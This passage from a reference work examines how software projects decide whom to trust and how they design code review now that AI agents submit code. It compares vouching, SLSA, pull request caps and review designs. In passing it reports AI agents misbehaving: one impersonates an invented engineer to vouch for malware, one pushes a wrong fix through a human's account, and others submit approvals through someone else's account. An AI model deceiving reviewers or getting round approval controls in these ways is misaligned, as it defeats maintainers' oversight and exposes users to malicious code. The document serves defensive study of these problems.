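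A list of approved people works better than a list of banned ones when new accounts are easy to create. A banned author can open a new account, as the agent in AISI's July incident considered doing, and be treated like any other stranger. With Vouch, the new account would start without anyone's support. Authors therefore lose more when they are refused, provided that the project withdraws its support from authors it catches and doesn't vouch for people too readily.

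Projects can also let Vouch read one another's lists, so that a contributor trusted in one is automatically trusted in others. That saves honest people from starting again everywhere, but it spreads mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 projects share their lists, a malicious newcomer approaches all of them, and each has an independent 2% chance of vouching for that person. The chance that at least one does so is

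1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

A project that relied on its own judgement would have faced a 2% risk. Projects can also share denunciations, so a project that catches the newcomer can warn the others, at least about that account. Hashimoto calls the system experimental. Ghostty, a terminal program, was the first project to use it.

None of these systems proves that the person behind an account wrote the code or even read it. The Fedora agent acted through an established contributor's account, whose owner blamed compromised credentials. An identity check lets a project hold a specific person responsible. This remains useful when an agent does the work, but only if that person knows what the agent is doing.

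### The number of approvers

A project can require several trusted people to approve a change instead of judging its author. On GitHub, only approvals from people with write access count towards the required number, and authors can't approve their own pull requests. Outsiders could still leave approvals that looked encouraging but didn't count. After many maintainers complained of spam, GitHub (2021) let them limit who may approve or request changes. Even with this limit, a false supporter can still praise the code in an ordinary comment.

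The most exact version of the rule is in SLSA, a security standard for software production. SLSA's *Source* has four levels. Level 1 requires a version control system, which stores each revision of the code. Level 2 adds a reliable history and a record of who changed what, and Level 3 adds continuously enforced technical controls, such as branch protection. Level 4 requires at least two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch. They can be the uploader and one reviewer, or two reviewers if the uploader is an outsider.

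SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an AI reviewer doesn't count. The malicious ETHcode change came from an outsider and was reviewed by one project member and GitHub's AI reviewer, so it would have had only one of the two trusted people SLSA requires. Reviewers must also approve the final revision, so that an author can't add something after the approval, and the system must show them clearly what the change does.

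The standard lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from the two-person rule. Its example is Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to the components a project uses. The organisation must authorise the robot to act in explicitly defined contexts, and nobody may be able to influence its identity or code on their own. A general coding agent seems a poor fit because its behaviour depends on what one person asks it to do, and text written by strangers can also influence it.

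Level 4 requires two people to agree to every change, which would have ruled out the direct commits Jia Tan made to xz. But the standard can't establish that the two people were independent or paid attention, and it only recommends that reviews cover security. By 2023 xz had two people with commit access, Lasse Collin and Jia Tan, so an approval from each could have met the requirement. A project with one maintainer can't reach Level 4, which gives the maintainer a reason to welcome a helpful stranger as the second trusted person.

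Even active projects apply approval requirements unevenly. In the five repositories that *Merged, Not Measured* compared, about 29% of human-written pull requests were merged without anyone else's approval, so the projects either did not require approval for every change or let some people bypass the rule. Five repositories are too small a sample to support much of a conclusion about open source in general.

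The Open Source Security Foundation's Scorecard tool rates public projects from 0 to 10 on practices such as code review and branch protection. In 2023 Nusrat Zahan and colleagues compared these ratings with reported vulnerabilities in npm and Python packages. Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities, perhaps because well-run projects attract more people who look for faults. A high score is evidence that a project follows good practices, but it does not measure how many bad changes its reviewers stop.

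### Owners of particular files

GitHub projects can also list the people or teams responsible for each part of the code in a file called CODEOWNERS. GitHub asks these owners to review changes to their part, and a project can block the merge until one of them approves. If Ana's online shop required this and a payments specialist owned the invoice code, Ben's approval alone would no longer be enough to merge a change to it.

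Requiring a file's owner to approve changes makes it more likely that someone who understands the code will be asked to look at it. The rule is just as useful when authors can easily build a reputation, because the owner must approve the change however well known the author is. It doesn't specify how carefully the owner must read the change. If a file has several owners, approval from one is enough, and a file that nobody thought important may have no owner.

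Ownership also concentrates work and pressure on a few people. If agents double the number of changes to the payment code, its owner gets twice as many requests and can't easily pass them to someone else. A persistent author can also use a public ownership file to find out whom to persuade.

### Holding back a newcomer's automated checks

Since 2021, GitHub has by default waited for a maintainer's approval before running automated checks on a first-time contributor's pull request. This approval only allows the checks to run and is separate from approving the code. GitHub added the rule because people were submitting changes that used projects' free computing time to mine cryptocurrency. It protects the machines that run the tests and lets a maintainer look at the change before its code runs.

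GitHub drops a project's hold on a newcomer once the project has merged one of their contributions. This rule reasonably saved maintainers time when a first contribution took an evening. Now a single machine-generated spelling correction is enough to lift the hold, so Neil would have lifted it for a near-stranger by merging any of those three pull requests.

GitHub treats its own coding agent, Copilot, more cautiously than human newcomers, who can run automated checks without approval once they have had one change merged. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that a person must by default approve the checks on Copilot's changes before they run, because those checks may have access to passwords or to the repository itself. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to turn off this requirement to get test results faster.

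### Fewer pull requests and more trustworthy ones

GitHub spent much of 2026 giving maintainers ways to reduce pull requests. Developers merged about 25 million a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million by mid-2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. In February, GitHub began letting projects switch pull requests off or accept them only from people with write access, as announced in its *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026).

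In June, GitHub added a less drastic option, a cap on how many pull requests a user without write access may have open in a repository at once (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Maintainers can exempt trusted contributors without giving them write access. An agent's pull requests count towards its user's limit, but drafts do not. In August, GitHub let organisations set the cap for all their repositories at once (*Set pull request limits at the organization level*, 2026).

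The maintainers GitHub quotes like the cap on open pull requests. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, says it has made the team want to review pull requests again. GitHub chose these testimonials to promote its own feature, but the benefit is plausible, because an author limited to two open pull requests has to choose the best two, and the maintainer has fewer to read.

However, a cap limits only the number of pull requests and does not show whether their authors can be trusted. The agent Kai Gritun opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories, so even a limit of one open pull request per repository would have held back at most eight of them. GitHub acknowledges this gap and is exploring limits that apply across repositories. But the agent that attacked myNetwork and the ETHcode attacker each needed only one pull request.

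A cap may still help with trust indirectly, by leaving reviewers more time. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers notice half of the bad changes they read and refuse 90% of those. If a shorter queue lets them read 60% of changes instead of 40%, they stop

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 27%

of bad changes instead of 18%. The gain would disappear if they used the time for something else, and no maintainer has published the measurements needed to check it.

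GitHub plans to let contributors exceed the cap automatically if they have already had a pull request merged in the repository, have an old enough account or belong to the organisation. Jia Tan would have met the first condition within months. The ETHcode attacker used an account created on the day of the attack, so the account-age test would have kept them under the cap, but they needed only one pull request, which the cap would still have allowed. These signals are good enough for deciding who may exceed the cap, but it would be dangerous if maintainers also used them to decide how carefully to read a change.

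### Disclosure rules and bans on unsupervised agents

Other projects have made rules about AI itself. According to The Shamblog, Matplotlib began requiring a person who can show that they understand the change because low-quality contributions were straining its maintainers. These contributions came at first from people who pasted in AI output, and later from agents acting alone as well. Schmalbach reports that guidance from Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, requires the human contributor to test, understand and explain an AI-assisted change, and to answer review comments personally. If the contributor can't, the project may close the pull request.

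Under the Linux kernel's guidance, contributors should name the AI tool that helped them, and agents may not add the sign-off line that certifies a contributor's right to submit a patch. Only a person can certify this and take responsibility for the code. However, the sign-off concerns licensing and doesn't establish that the code is safe.

These rules work on contributors who are honest, or at least don't hide what they are. MJ Rathbun presented itself as an AI agent, so Scott Shambaugh could apply matplotlib's rule at once, but the agent on myNetwork posed as a German engineer it had invented, and Sinan Can Demir took it for a person. Asking contributors to explain their code is also a weaker test than it used to be, because an agent can write a fluent explanation for a person to paste in, or answer the questions itself. The Fedora agent gave plenty of explanations for a wrong fix. A live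 conversation would be harder to fake, but few volunteer projects could hold one with every newcomer.

A disclosure rule still lets maintainers bar someone they catch concealing an agent, without having to prove that the code was malicious.

### What closed doors cost honest newcomers

Some developers think GitHub's new settings go too far. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) quotes a commenter who called the February restrictions "anti-OSS" (hostile to open-source software) and warned that they would "gatekeep new members". The commenter wanted GitHub to detect agents' pull requests and let projects block only those. Others replied that maintainers could always turn down outside work and had been asking for such a setting for years. The magazine found little public opposition overall, but people who never got to contribute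 are unlikely to join the discussion.

Blocking only agents would be fairer to newcomers if GitHub could do it reliably. GitHub can identify an agent that uses its own account, but an agent working through a person's account may look like that person. A detector would therefore stop the agents that are most open about being agents and miss the ones that pose as people.

A cap on pull requests does less damage than shutting newcomers out. Schmalbach points out that newcomers sometimes open rough pull requests while they learn, and that a cap leaves room for someone working on one change while limiting someone who submits many generated ones. Vouching falls between the two, since a beginner can still contribute but has to find a sponsor first, which is easier for people who already know someone on the project.

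A project that restricts pull requests to collaborators might lose people like Demir, who found the malware in myNetwork while trying to improve his CV, the motive Neil complains about. The restriction would have stopped the agent from opening its own pull request. Demir could still have commented on other people's, but he would have had less reason to look at the project. Since June 2026, projects have also been able to stop outsiders from opening issues, the reports in which people describe bugs. Doing so makes it harder for a stranger to warn the project.

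### When the agent works inside the company

Nearly all of these rules regulate strangers. A company's own agent isn't a stranger, because the company gives it an account, access to private code and often the ability to open pull requests all day. It needs no sponsor and has no newcomer period. Its track record is also hard to interpret, since the company can replace the underlying model while keeping the agent's name. For example, after a model upgrade, Anthropic's fault-finding agent asked another agent to push a fix for the first time.

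The remaining protection is a rule about whether the person who asked an agent for a change may also approve it. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the requester's approval of Copilot's work doesn't count towards the required number. Another version of the guidance adds that someone else must approve the change before it is merged. The rule treats the requester as the author of whatever they ask Copilot to write. This is sensible because the requester wants the change and has described the problem in their own terms, so they may share the agent's misunderstanding.

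GitHub can apply this rule because it has a record of who gave Copilot the task. If Ana used another company's agent and it opened the pull request under its own name, GitHub might have no record of her request and might accept her approval as independent. An agent that could use both her account and Ben's could satisfy the rule without either of them, much as agents at Bashi AI submitted approvals through Manji's account.

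Anthropic's Claude Code team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, "who can be the author" (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). Claude writes about 90% of that team's code, so the author will usually be the person who asked for the change. A program rates the risk of each pull request and sets the number of human approvals it needs at zero, one or two. Changes to some parts of the code always need a person.

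Wang's team relies on several other checks. Claude runs the tests and a second agent reads the diff before the pull request opens. More agents then look for bugs and security problems, and any unresolved finding blocks the merge. Anthropic's staff use a new version before the public does, and the team can quickly switch a feature off. In Wang's view, asking whether a person read the code is an "imprecise proxy" for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it.

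The volume of changes explains much of this. Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, went from about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Reading each change for five minutes would take people 2,500 hours a day, or the full-time work of more than 300 people.

To check that less human review does no harm, the team tracks reverted changes and incidents. Between June and September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. The number of reverted changes may still have risen, because if merges had doubled and the share had fallen by 40%, there would have been 20% more of them.

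Reverts and incidents are good measures of ordinary bugs, which people tend to notice, but poor measures of deliberate sabotage, because a team can't revert a backdoor it hasn't found. The revert rate for xz would have looked excellent in the days after Jia Tan released the backdoored version. The team's separate security review and the code paths that always require human review may cover this risk, but it's impossible to tell from the published figures.

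Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also counts code review among the company's protections against its own models. It lists pull request reviews under "blocking interventions", along with sandboxing, which confines a model to a restricted environment, and puts monitoring of a model's past actions in a separate category. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report covers the period to 15 July and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Its coverage therefore ends before much of the growth that Wang describes. The protection a blocking review offers also depends on whether a colleague, the requester or another copy of Claude carries it out.

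*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers could judge Anthropic's argument but could not watch how its engineers approve changes. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed, and it expects different terms in future.

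Other companies also let AI approve some code. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes an AI as the only reviewer needed for a limited set of low-risk changes. Atomic Object's *Here's What I'm Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* describes a client's team that can now merge code with only an AI tool's approval, and its author regrets losing a way to learn about unfamiliar parts of the system. Anthropic's advice to its customers is more conservative than its own practice. In its *AI in the PR review loop*, the AI's findings neither approve nor block a change on their own, and a code owner still has to approve it.

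Companies that let an AI reviewer approve changes need grounds for trusting it, and Anthropic uses the oldest one, a track record. New AI reviewers there start in what Clinton calls shadow mode, in which a person must approve each of their comments until they have earned trust. The security team also tries to get malicious changes past them. Catching these planted attacks is evidence that a reviewer can detect malicious changes, which a long history of reviewing harmless ones can't provide. The same could be said of a human reviewer, but open-source projects have no comparable test for the people they give commit access to.

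## Review designs compared: which ones leave less to persuasion

Permission rules determine whose changes reach a reviewer, but someone still has to judge each change. A project can organise review so that this judgement depends less on what the author says or seems to be. At one extreme, a maintainer approves a change because a familiar colleague calls it safe, and at the other, a failed test blocks the merge whoever the author is. Most review designs lie in between and make it more likely that someone reads a bad change, notices the fault or refuses to approve it.

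Nobody appears to have tested these designs on human reviewers while an AI author argued back. The evidence comes from honest authors, from hospitals and other workplaces, and from AI reviewers, so part of the comparison rests on reasoning rather than evidence.

### Hiding the author's name

Reviewers who don't know who wrote a change can't be reassured by the author's reputation. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, 2021) describes a field experiment with anonymous review at Google in early 2019. A browser extension removed authors' usernames from the company's review tool and related emails, and 300 engineers reviewed 5,217 changes this way. Another 95 engineers, chosen at random from the same volunteers, reviewed 1,935 changes with names showing.

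After approving each change, the engineers in the first group tried to name its author. In ordinary reviews they were right 77% of the time, mostly because they recognised the part of the code or the kind of change. Often the author had contacted them about it. Google also has "readability" reviews, which check that a change follows good practice in its programming language. Google assigns these reviews at random to people from a queue that can hold hundreds, and those reviewers named the author correctly only 5% of the time.

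Anonymity did not measurably slow the reviews. Both groups spent a little longer on each change than they had before the experiment, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. Engineers were also no more likely to later undo anonymously reviewed changes than changes the same reviewers had reviewed just before or after the experiment. This finding, like Anthropic's revert rate, is reassuring only about ordinary bugs.

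Of the 198 people who answered a question about the main benefit of hiding the author's name, 36% had noticed none and 33% described more thorough reviews. One wrote that not knowing the author made them "pay more attention to the content than I would have otherwise". Another admitted being more willing to approve a trusted person's change without fully understanding it. The most common complaint, in 48% of 233 answers, was missing context, such as the reason for a change or its urgency. Reviewers could press a button to reveal the name but did so in only 47 reviews, sometimes to check that the author had permission to make the change.

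Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not measure whether bias fell, and they had no reason to think that any author was hostile. They suggest that open-source projects start anonymous review with newcomers' pull requests, where reviewers lose the least context. For a project worried about someone cultivating a reviewer, that is the wrong place to start, because newcomers have no reputation to exploit. Contributors who do have one are also the easiest to recognise. Lasse Collin would have recognised Jia Tan's work on xz without a name, because hardly anyone else was contributing that much. An author who wants to be recognised can also mention earlier work in the description.

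In one experiment, people checked faulty code better when they knew an AI model had written it. A review tool could therefore label a change as an agent's work while hiding whose account it came from. The project would still have to keep the identity on file, because otherwise it couldn't bar anyone from contributing.

### Reading the explanation last

A review tool could also show the diff first and hold back the author's explanation until the reviewer has written down a provisional verdict and any doubts. In the invoice example, Ben would ask about 29 February before reading Ana's assurance that she had tested unusual dates. He could still change his mind, but he would have his own note to compare with her argument. This should mainly help reviewers notice faults, and perhaps help them a little to refuse the change.

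A cognitive forcing function is an interruption that stops people from accepting advice automatically. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), these interruptions reduced over-reliance on AI advice in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three versions failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly among those less inclined to think hard about a problem. The paper reports no known tests of these interruptions against manipulation over a longer conversation, which a persistent AI code author would try.

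Reviewers still need descriptions, because they can't tell whether a change works without knowing what it is for. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026), in *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description*, surveyed developers' views and analysed 80,000 GitHub pull requests. Developers particularly valued a statement of the change's purpose and an explanation of the code, which preserve the reasons for a change after people forget them. However, the element that best predicted acceptance was a line stating what kind of feedback the author wanted, which has no direct bearing on whether the code is right. This may be because careful authors are more likely to write one.

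A compromise would be to show reviewers the purpose of the change at once, taken from the bug report or the original request, and delay only the arguments that the change is correct and safe. This delay may hinder reviewers less when the code comes from an agent, because they say they already rely less on the description. Rahman and colleagues asked practitioners to rank eight review activities by the time they take. Working out the intent from the description came first for human-written changes and fourth for AI-written ones.

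### Checks the reviewer runs

In an evidence-first review, approval depends on results produced by the reviewer or by a system outside the author's control. Ben doesn't need to believe Ana about leap years if he can create an invoice for 29 February and check the date printed on it. Such results help reviewers notice problems, and a failed test is easier to defend than an opinion. The Anaconda maintainer at Fedora might have resisted the agent's explanations for longer if they had been able to point to a broken installation.

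Many practitioners say they work this way with AI-written code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 65.0% would run or inspect tests to check difficult logic in an AI-written change, compared with 52.1% for a human-written one. Similarly, 20.5% would rewrite part of the logic themselves in an AI-written change, compared with 11.1% in a human-written one. About half (52.6%) sometimes just trust a human author's reasoning, while 15.0% would trust an AI's output because the tests pass. These figures are self-reported. In a companion paper, Rahman and colleagues leave the question of which kinds of evidence improve reviews of agents' code to future research.

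The most likely reason for people to skip these checks is the effort. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance on an AI only when checking its answer took less work than solving the problem alone. A project can lower that effort by giving each pull request an isolated, running copy of the program that reviewers can open with one click. Isolation also protects the reviewer's computer if the code is malicious.

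The evidence also has to be independent of the agent that wrote the code. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that kept logs of its AI agent's sessions, with readable summaries for later reviewers. The AI-written summaries shortened or obscured the agent's decisions. Instructions to preserve the important decisions can help, but a reviewer who uses such a summary still relies on the agent's own account of its work.

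A major weakness of running the code is that the result depends on which cases the reviewer tests. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, wrong programs often passed the tests that students chose. An author who lists the cases worth testing can steer a reviewer away from the one that fails, so reviewers should choose some cases before they read the list. Other questions, such as whether a design will be safe to maintain, have no quick test, so the author's arguments influence those judgments as much as they would if the reviewer ran nothing.

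### Smaller changes

A size limit makes reviewers more likely to read the whole change and notice any problems. Under a 200-line limit, the 4,000-line ETHcode pull request would have become at least 20 pull requests. Reviewing them would have taken about as long in total, but the reviewers could have spread the work over several days. They could also have rejected one part without rejecting the whole modernisation.

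Splitting work into smaller pull requests means more of them, each with its own wait for review, and makes it harder for reviewers to see how the parts fit together. Twenty approvals also look like a track record, although they may all be for one piece of work.

A small change is easier to check, but reviewers should not treat it as safer. The University of Minnesota's flawed Linux patches, for example, were small. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 57.7% said that size influences their initial trust in an AI-written change, compared with 45.0% for a human-written one. Size limits give an author fewer lines to argue about, but they don't otherwise restrict the author's attempts to persuade the reviewer.

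### A second reviewer the author can't reach

Take the invented reviewer from the start of this reference, who stops 36% of bad changes. If a second reviewer is equally good, works independently and can also block the merge, the chance that at least one of them stops a bad change is

1 − (0.64 × 0.64) ≈ 59%

It is essential that either reviewer can block the merge. If the project needs only one approval and the author may ask somebody else after a refusal, the change fails only if both reviewers refuse it. The chance of that is 0.36 × 0.36, or about 13%, compared with 36% for a single reviewer. Letting the author choose a second reviewer can therefore be worse than having only one.

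Independence matters just as much. On myNetwork, "Lena Brandt" vouched for malicious code in front of everyone who opened the discussion. If two reviewers both rely on an endorsement like that, the second misses whatever the first missed. Say this happens with 90% of bad changes, and the reviewers judge the other 10% independently:

0.9 × 36% + 0.1 × 59% ≈ 38%

The project has doubled its reviewing and gained two percentage points.

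Hospital medication checks show how easily a reviewer can be influenced even when nobody is lying. Many hospitals require two nurses to check a child's medicine. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 young patients. According to the review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and those checks did not significantly reduce errors.

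*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observations in children's wards, calls the second medication check "performative at best". Nurses were short of time, and some thought the check unnecessary for familiar drugs. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A maintainer might say the same of a contributor whose last 50 changes were fine. Checking a dose is simpler than reviewing code, so the figures don't carry over, but two signatures are clearly weak evidence that two people each assessed the work.

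People may also make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. In an experiment on monitoring an automated system, participants who worked with a crewmate cross-checked it significantly less than those who worked alone, and a pair's total number of checks did not differ significantly from one person's. If sharing the job cut each reviewer's chance of stopping a bad change from 36% to 20%, the pair would stop 1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 36% of bad changes, the same as one reviewer working alone.

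Google's readability queue comes close to avoiding these problems, because authors don't choose the reviewer and the two rarely know each other. But it doesn't prevent contact between them. In the few readability reviews where the reviewer knew who the author was, the most common reason was that the author had contacted them. Of all the contacts outside the review tool whose purpose reviewers explained, 31% involved an author introducing a change, asking for a review or urging speed. Such messages are normal among colleagues, but a second reviewer shouldn't receive them. The second reviewer should also record a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's, much as a second nurse should check a dose against the original order.

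This design would double the reviewing time in projects that already have too little. A reviewer picked at random may also know the code less well, and earlier research at Microsoft linked familiarity with the code to more useful comments. Pairing one reviewer who knows the code with one who doesn't know the author would keep some of both advantages.

The person who directs an agent shouldn't count as the second reviewer, as is already the rule for GitHub's Copilot. *Bridging the Gap* draws the same conclusion from a quality standard for nuclear facilities, which requires someone other than the originator to verify the work.

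### Refusals that carry over

Rejecting a change usually stops only that attempt, because the author can rephrase the case, wait for another maintainer or return under a new name. Even a sound objection may be dropped during the first discussion. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) cites a documented case in which a reviewer worried that a change would leak sensitive data, but the concern was dropped after the developer defended the implementation as a deliberate choice.

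To make objections last longer, a review tool could attach each one to the change and show it to everyone who reviews a later version. The merge would stay blocked until a test resolved the objection or a second person who had stayed out of the argument lifted it. This would mainly strengthen a reviewer's ability to refuse a change. At Fedora, one maintainer could both raise the objection and drop it, and at Bashi AI an engineer's precondition did not block the merge.

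Suppose an author tries three times, and later reviewers who see an earlier objection always notice the fault if they read the change. With the usual invented figures for reading and refusing, each of them stops it 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. The chance of stopping all three attempts is

0.36 × 0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 19%

compared with about 5% when each reviewer starts afresh. Barring the author after the first refusal would raise it to 36%, because there would be only one attempt. In both cases the first review limits the result, since nothing carries over until somebody has objected.

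A barred author can return under a new account, but a recorded objection to a change still applies as long as someone recognises the change when it is resubmitted. Mistaken objections also last, and an honest newcomer may not know how to get one lifted. Letting a test settle the dispute gives the newcomer a way to resolve it that doesn't depend on charm or persistence. The argument for this design is based on arithmetic and a few incidents, and nobody has tested it in an experiment.

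### Limiting what one approval can do

A project can also assume that someone will eventually win over a reviewer, and limit how far the resulting change can spread. One way is to give merge and release rights to different people. On xz, Jia Tan came to hold both, and from January 2024 also controlled the project's web page, according to the *Timeline of the xz open source attack*.

If Collin had kept the right to release, Jia Tan could not have used commit access alone to publish an archive containing a file that was missing from the repository. Separating the rights to commit and release also helps against account theft, since someone who steals one account can't both change the code and publish it. But Collin lacked the time to do everything himself, so keeping this job would have left him without the help he needed. An automated service could build each release from the repository, but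 whoever controls its settings would effectively hold the right to release. The person who holds that right can also be persuaded, or may assume that merged code needs no further review.

Reproducible builds remove some of that reliance on people. A project fixes every tool and setting used to turn source code into a release, so anyone who repeats the process gets an identical file. Outsiders build their own copy and compare its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with that of the published release. If the fingerprints differ, the release contains something the published source doesn't account for, whatever explanation the author gives.

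Comparing a release archive with its repository is useful only if mismatches are unusual. In 2024, release archives like those of xz routinely contained generated files that were absent from the repository, so an extra one raised no suspicion. On the day Freund reported the backdoor, Arch Linux switched to building its xz package directly from the repository instead of from the release archive.

Reproducible builds ensure that users get the code that was open to review, but not that anybody reviewed it properly. The ETHcode attack went through an approved pull request, so a reproducible release would still have included the malicious change. Setting up reproducible builds also takes engineering time, which volunteer projects may struggle to find.

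Waiting periods give other people time to find a problem before most users install a release. A two-week wait would have protected users from the malicious code in ETHcode, because Microsoft removed ETHcode from its marketplace nine days after the malicious pull request appeared. Even a 30-day wait would have been too short for the xz backdoor, which Freund reported 33 days after the first compromised release, and for the malicious code in event-stream, which went unreported for 11 weeks.

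A delay helps only if somebody uses or examines the new version in the meantime, as Freund was doing when he noticed the slow logins. It also gives a persuasive author time to explain warnings away. Within nine days of the release, an error-checking tool was reporting problems in the part of xz that contained the backdoor. Jia Tan then published a supposed fix, which the *Timeline* calls an effective misdirection.

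A fixed waiting period gives maintainers a reason to say no without having to judge the person asking. When Hans Jansen and other unknown accounts pressed Debian to update xz, a developer could have answered that every release waits 30 days. The main drawback is that security fixes arrive late. Projects therefore need an exception for emergencies, and attackers will claim to have one, so it would be safer if someone other than the author of the change had to confirm the emergency.

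### Planted faults

None of these designs shows whether reviewers are still examining the code. Airports have long tested their screeners for the same problem during ordinary work. Threat image projection software occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. A software project could have a trusted insider submit changes with known faults, record what reviewers do, and withdraw the changes before anyone can merge them.

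Such tests would measure how often reviewers read a change and notice its fault. If the insider also defended the faulty change with prepared arguments, the tests would show how often reviewers abandon a correct objection, which hardly anyone has measured. Anthropic already tests its AI reviewers with planted attacks, but human reviewers would have to consent first, which the Linux maintainers had no chance to do.

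Measuring how well one reviewer catches planted faults takes a long time. If someone reviews ten changes every working day and one in 100 contains a planted fault, they will see one every two weeks and need 40 working weeks to see 20. If they catch 15 of those 20, their true success rate could still be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. A team could get an answer sooner by pooling its results, but the average could hide a reviewer who approves everything.

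Planting more faults would speed this up and might keep reviewers alert, since observers miss more when targets are rare. It would also waste more of reviewers' time and could damage their relations with honest contributors, whom they might begin to suspect. A good score applies only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

### AI reviewers as a second line

AI reviewers can read every change without tiring. However, published tests by Melo and colleagues and by Alexopoulos and colleagues (*When AI Agrees Too Much*, 2026) show that the way a change is described can sway them too.

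In the same tests, when Alexopoulos and colleagues withheld the author's description from the AI reviewers, detection recovered in every affected case. An AI reviewer that sees only the code loses context, as a person would, but a project can run it twice, with and without the description, and compare the verdicts.

Other defences have worked less well. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave AI models vulnerable code with false notes saying that a necessary safety check was present. Telling the models to treat such notes as unverified did not reliably help. Accuracy rose by only about five percentage points when a model reached a verdict before seeing the notes, which is equivalent to reading the explanation last. It helped more to add a separate step that compared each claim with the code and showed the model which claims the code contradicted. This raised one model's accuracy from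 54% to 66%. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, but that gain could have been chance.

Human reviewers might benefit from the same separation. A reviewer could list an author's claims and have somebody else check each one without seeing the surrounding argument. But the models in these tests judged fixed statements and never had to hold a position against an author who kept replying, so the result is only weak evidence about people.

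An AI reviewer can also make the human reviewer less effective. IFLScience reports an experiment in which people inspected parts for about 90 minutes alongside a robot. Towards the end, when they could see that the robot had already flagged several errors, they caught fewer defects themselves. The researchers suspect that people were looking at the parts without really taking them in.

Some invented figures show why this matters more with a hostile author. Suppose an AI reviewer catches half of all bad changes independently of the person, who relaxes and reads 40% of changes instead of 80%. The person now stops 18% of bad changes instead of 36%, but together they stop

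1 − (0.82 × 0.5) = 59%

which is a large improvement. If an attacker's description cuts the AI's share to 10%, they stop

1 − (0.82 × 0.9) ≈ 26%

and the project would have been better off with the person alone. It would see only the improvement in its ordinary work, because most of its authors are honest. To avoid this, the person should finish reviewing before the AI's findings appear, and a clean AI report should never shorten the human review of critical code.

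### How the designs compare

Only the defences for AI reviewers have been tested against deliberately misleading claims in published work. The field evidence on anonymous review and independent double-checks comes from authors and nurses who were honest. The incidents from xz to Fedora support the other designs by showing where approval failed, but they don't show that a different design would have succeeded.

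If a project can adopt only a few of these, checks that reviewers run themselves and releases built from reviewed source seem the best measures to start with, because an author can't change a failed test or a mismatched fingerprint by persuasion. A second reviewer is worth adding mainly for critical code, and only if the author can't choose or contact that person. Asking reviewers to look for security faults takes almost no extra effort and works with any of the designs.

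| Design | What it strengthens | Main cost | What it still leaves to persuasion | Tested against a persuasive author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden author name | Notice, refuse | Lost context | Authors whom reviewers recognise; all arguments | No; field experiment with honest authors |
| Explanation last | Notice | Purpose may be unclear | Arguments after the first verdict | Not on people; little gain for AI reviewers |
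| Checks the reviewer runs | Notice, refuse | Time | Which cases to test; untestable questions | Not on people; claim-by-claim checks helped one of two AI models |
| Small changes | Read, notice | More pull requests | Description and arguments | No |
| Independent second reviewer | All three steps | Double the reviewing | Endorsements that both reviewers see | No; field evidence from nurses |
| Refusals that carry over | Refuse | Mistaken objections last | The first review; new identities | No; reasoning and incidents |
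| Separate merge and release rights | A second decision before release | Another trusted person | Winning over the releaser as well | No; reasoning and incidents |
| Reproducible builds | Match between release and source | Engineering work | Anything in the approved source | No; the comparison itself involves no persuasion |
| Waiting periods | Time for others to notice | Late security fixes | Claims of urgency; false explanations of warnings | No; reasoning and incidents |
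| Planted faults | Measurement of all three steps | Reviewers' time and goodwill | Everything, until the project acts on the results | No, but they could provide the test |
| AI reviewer as second line | Read, notice | Less careful human review | Misleading descriptions, unless withheld | Yes; AI reviewers were swayed, and withholding descriptions helped |
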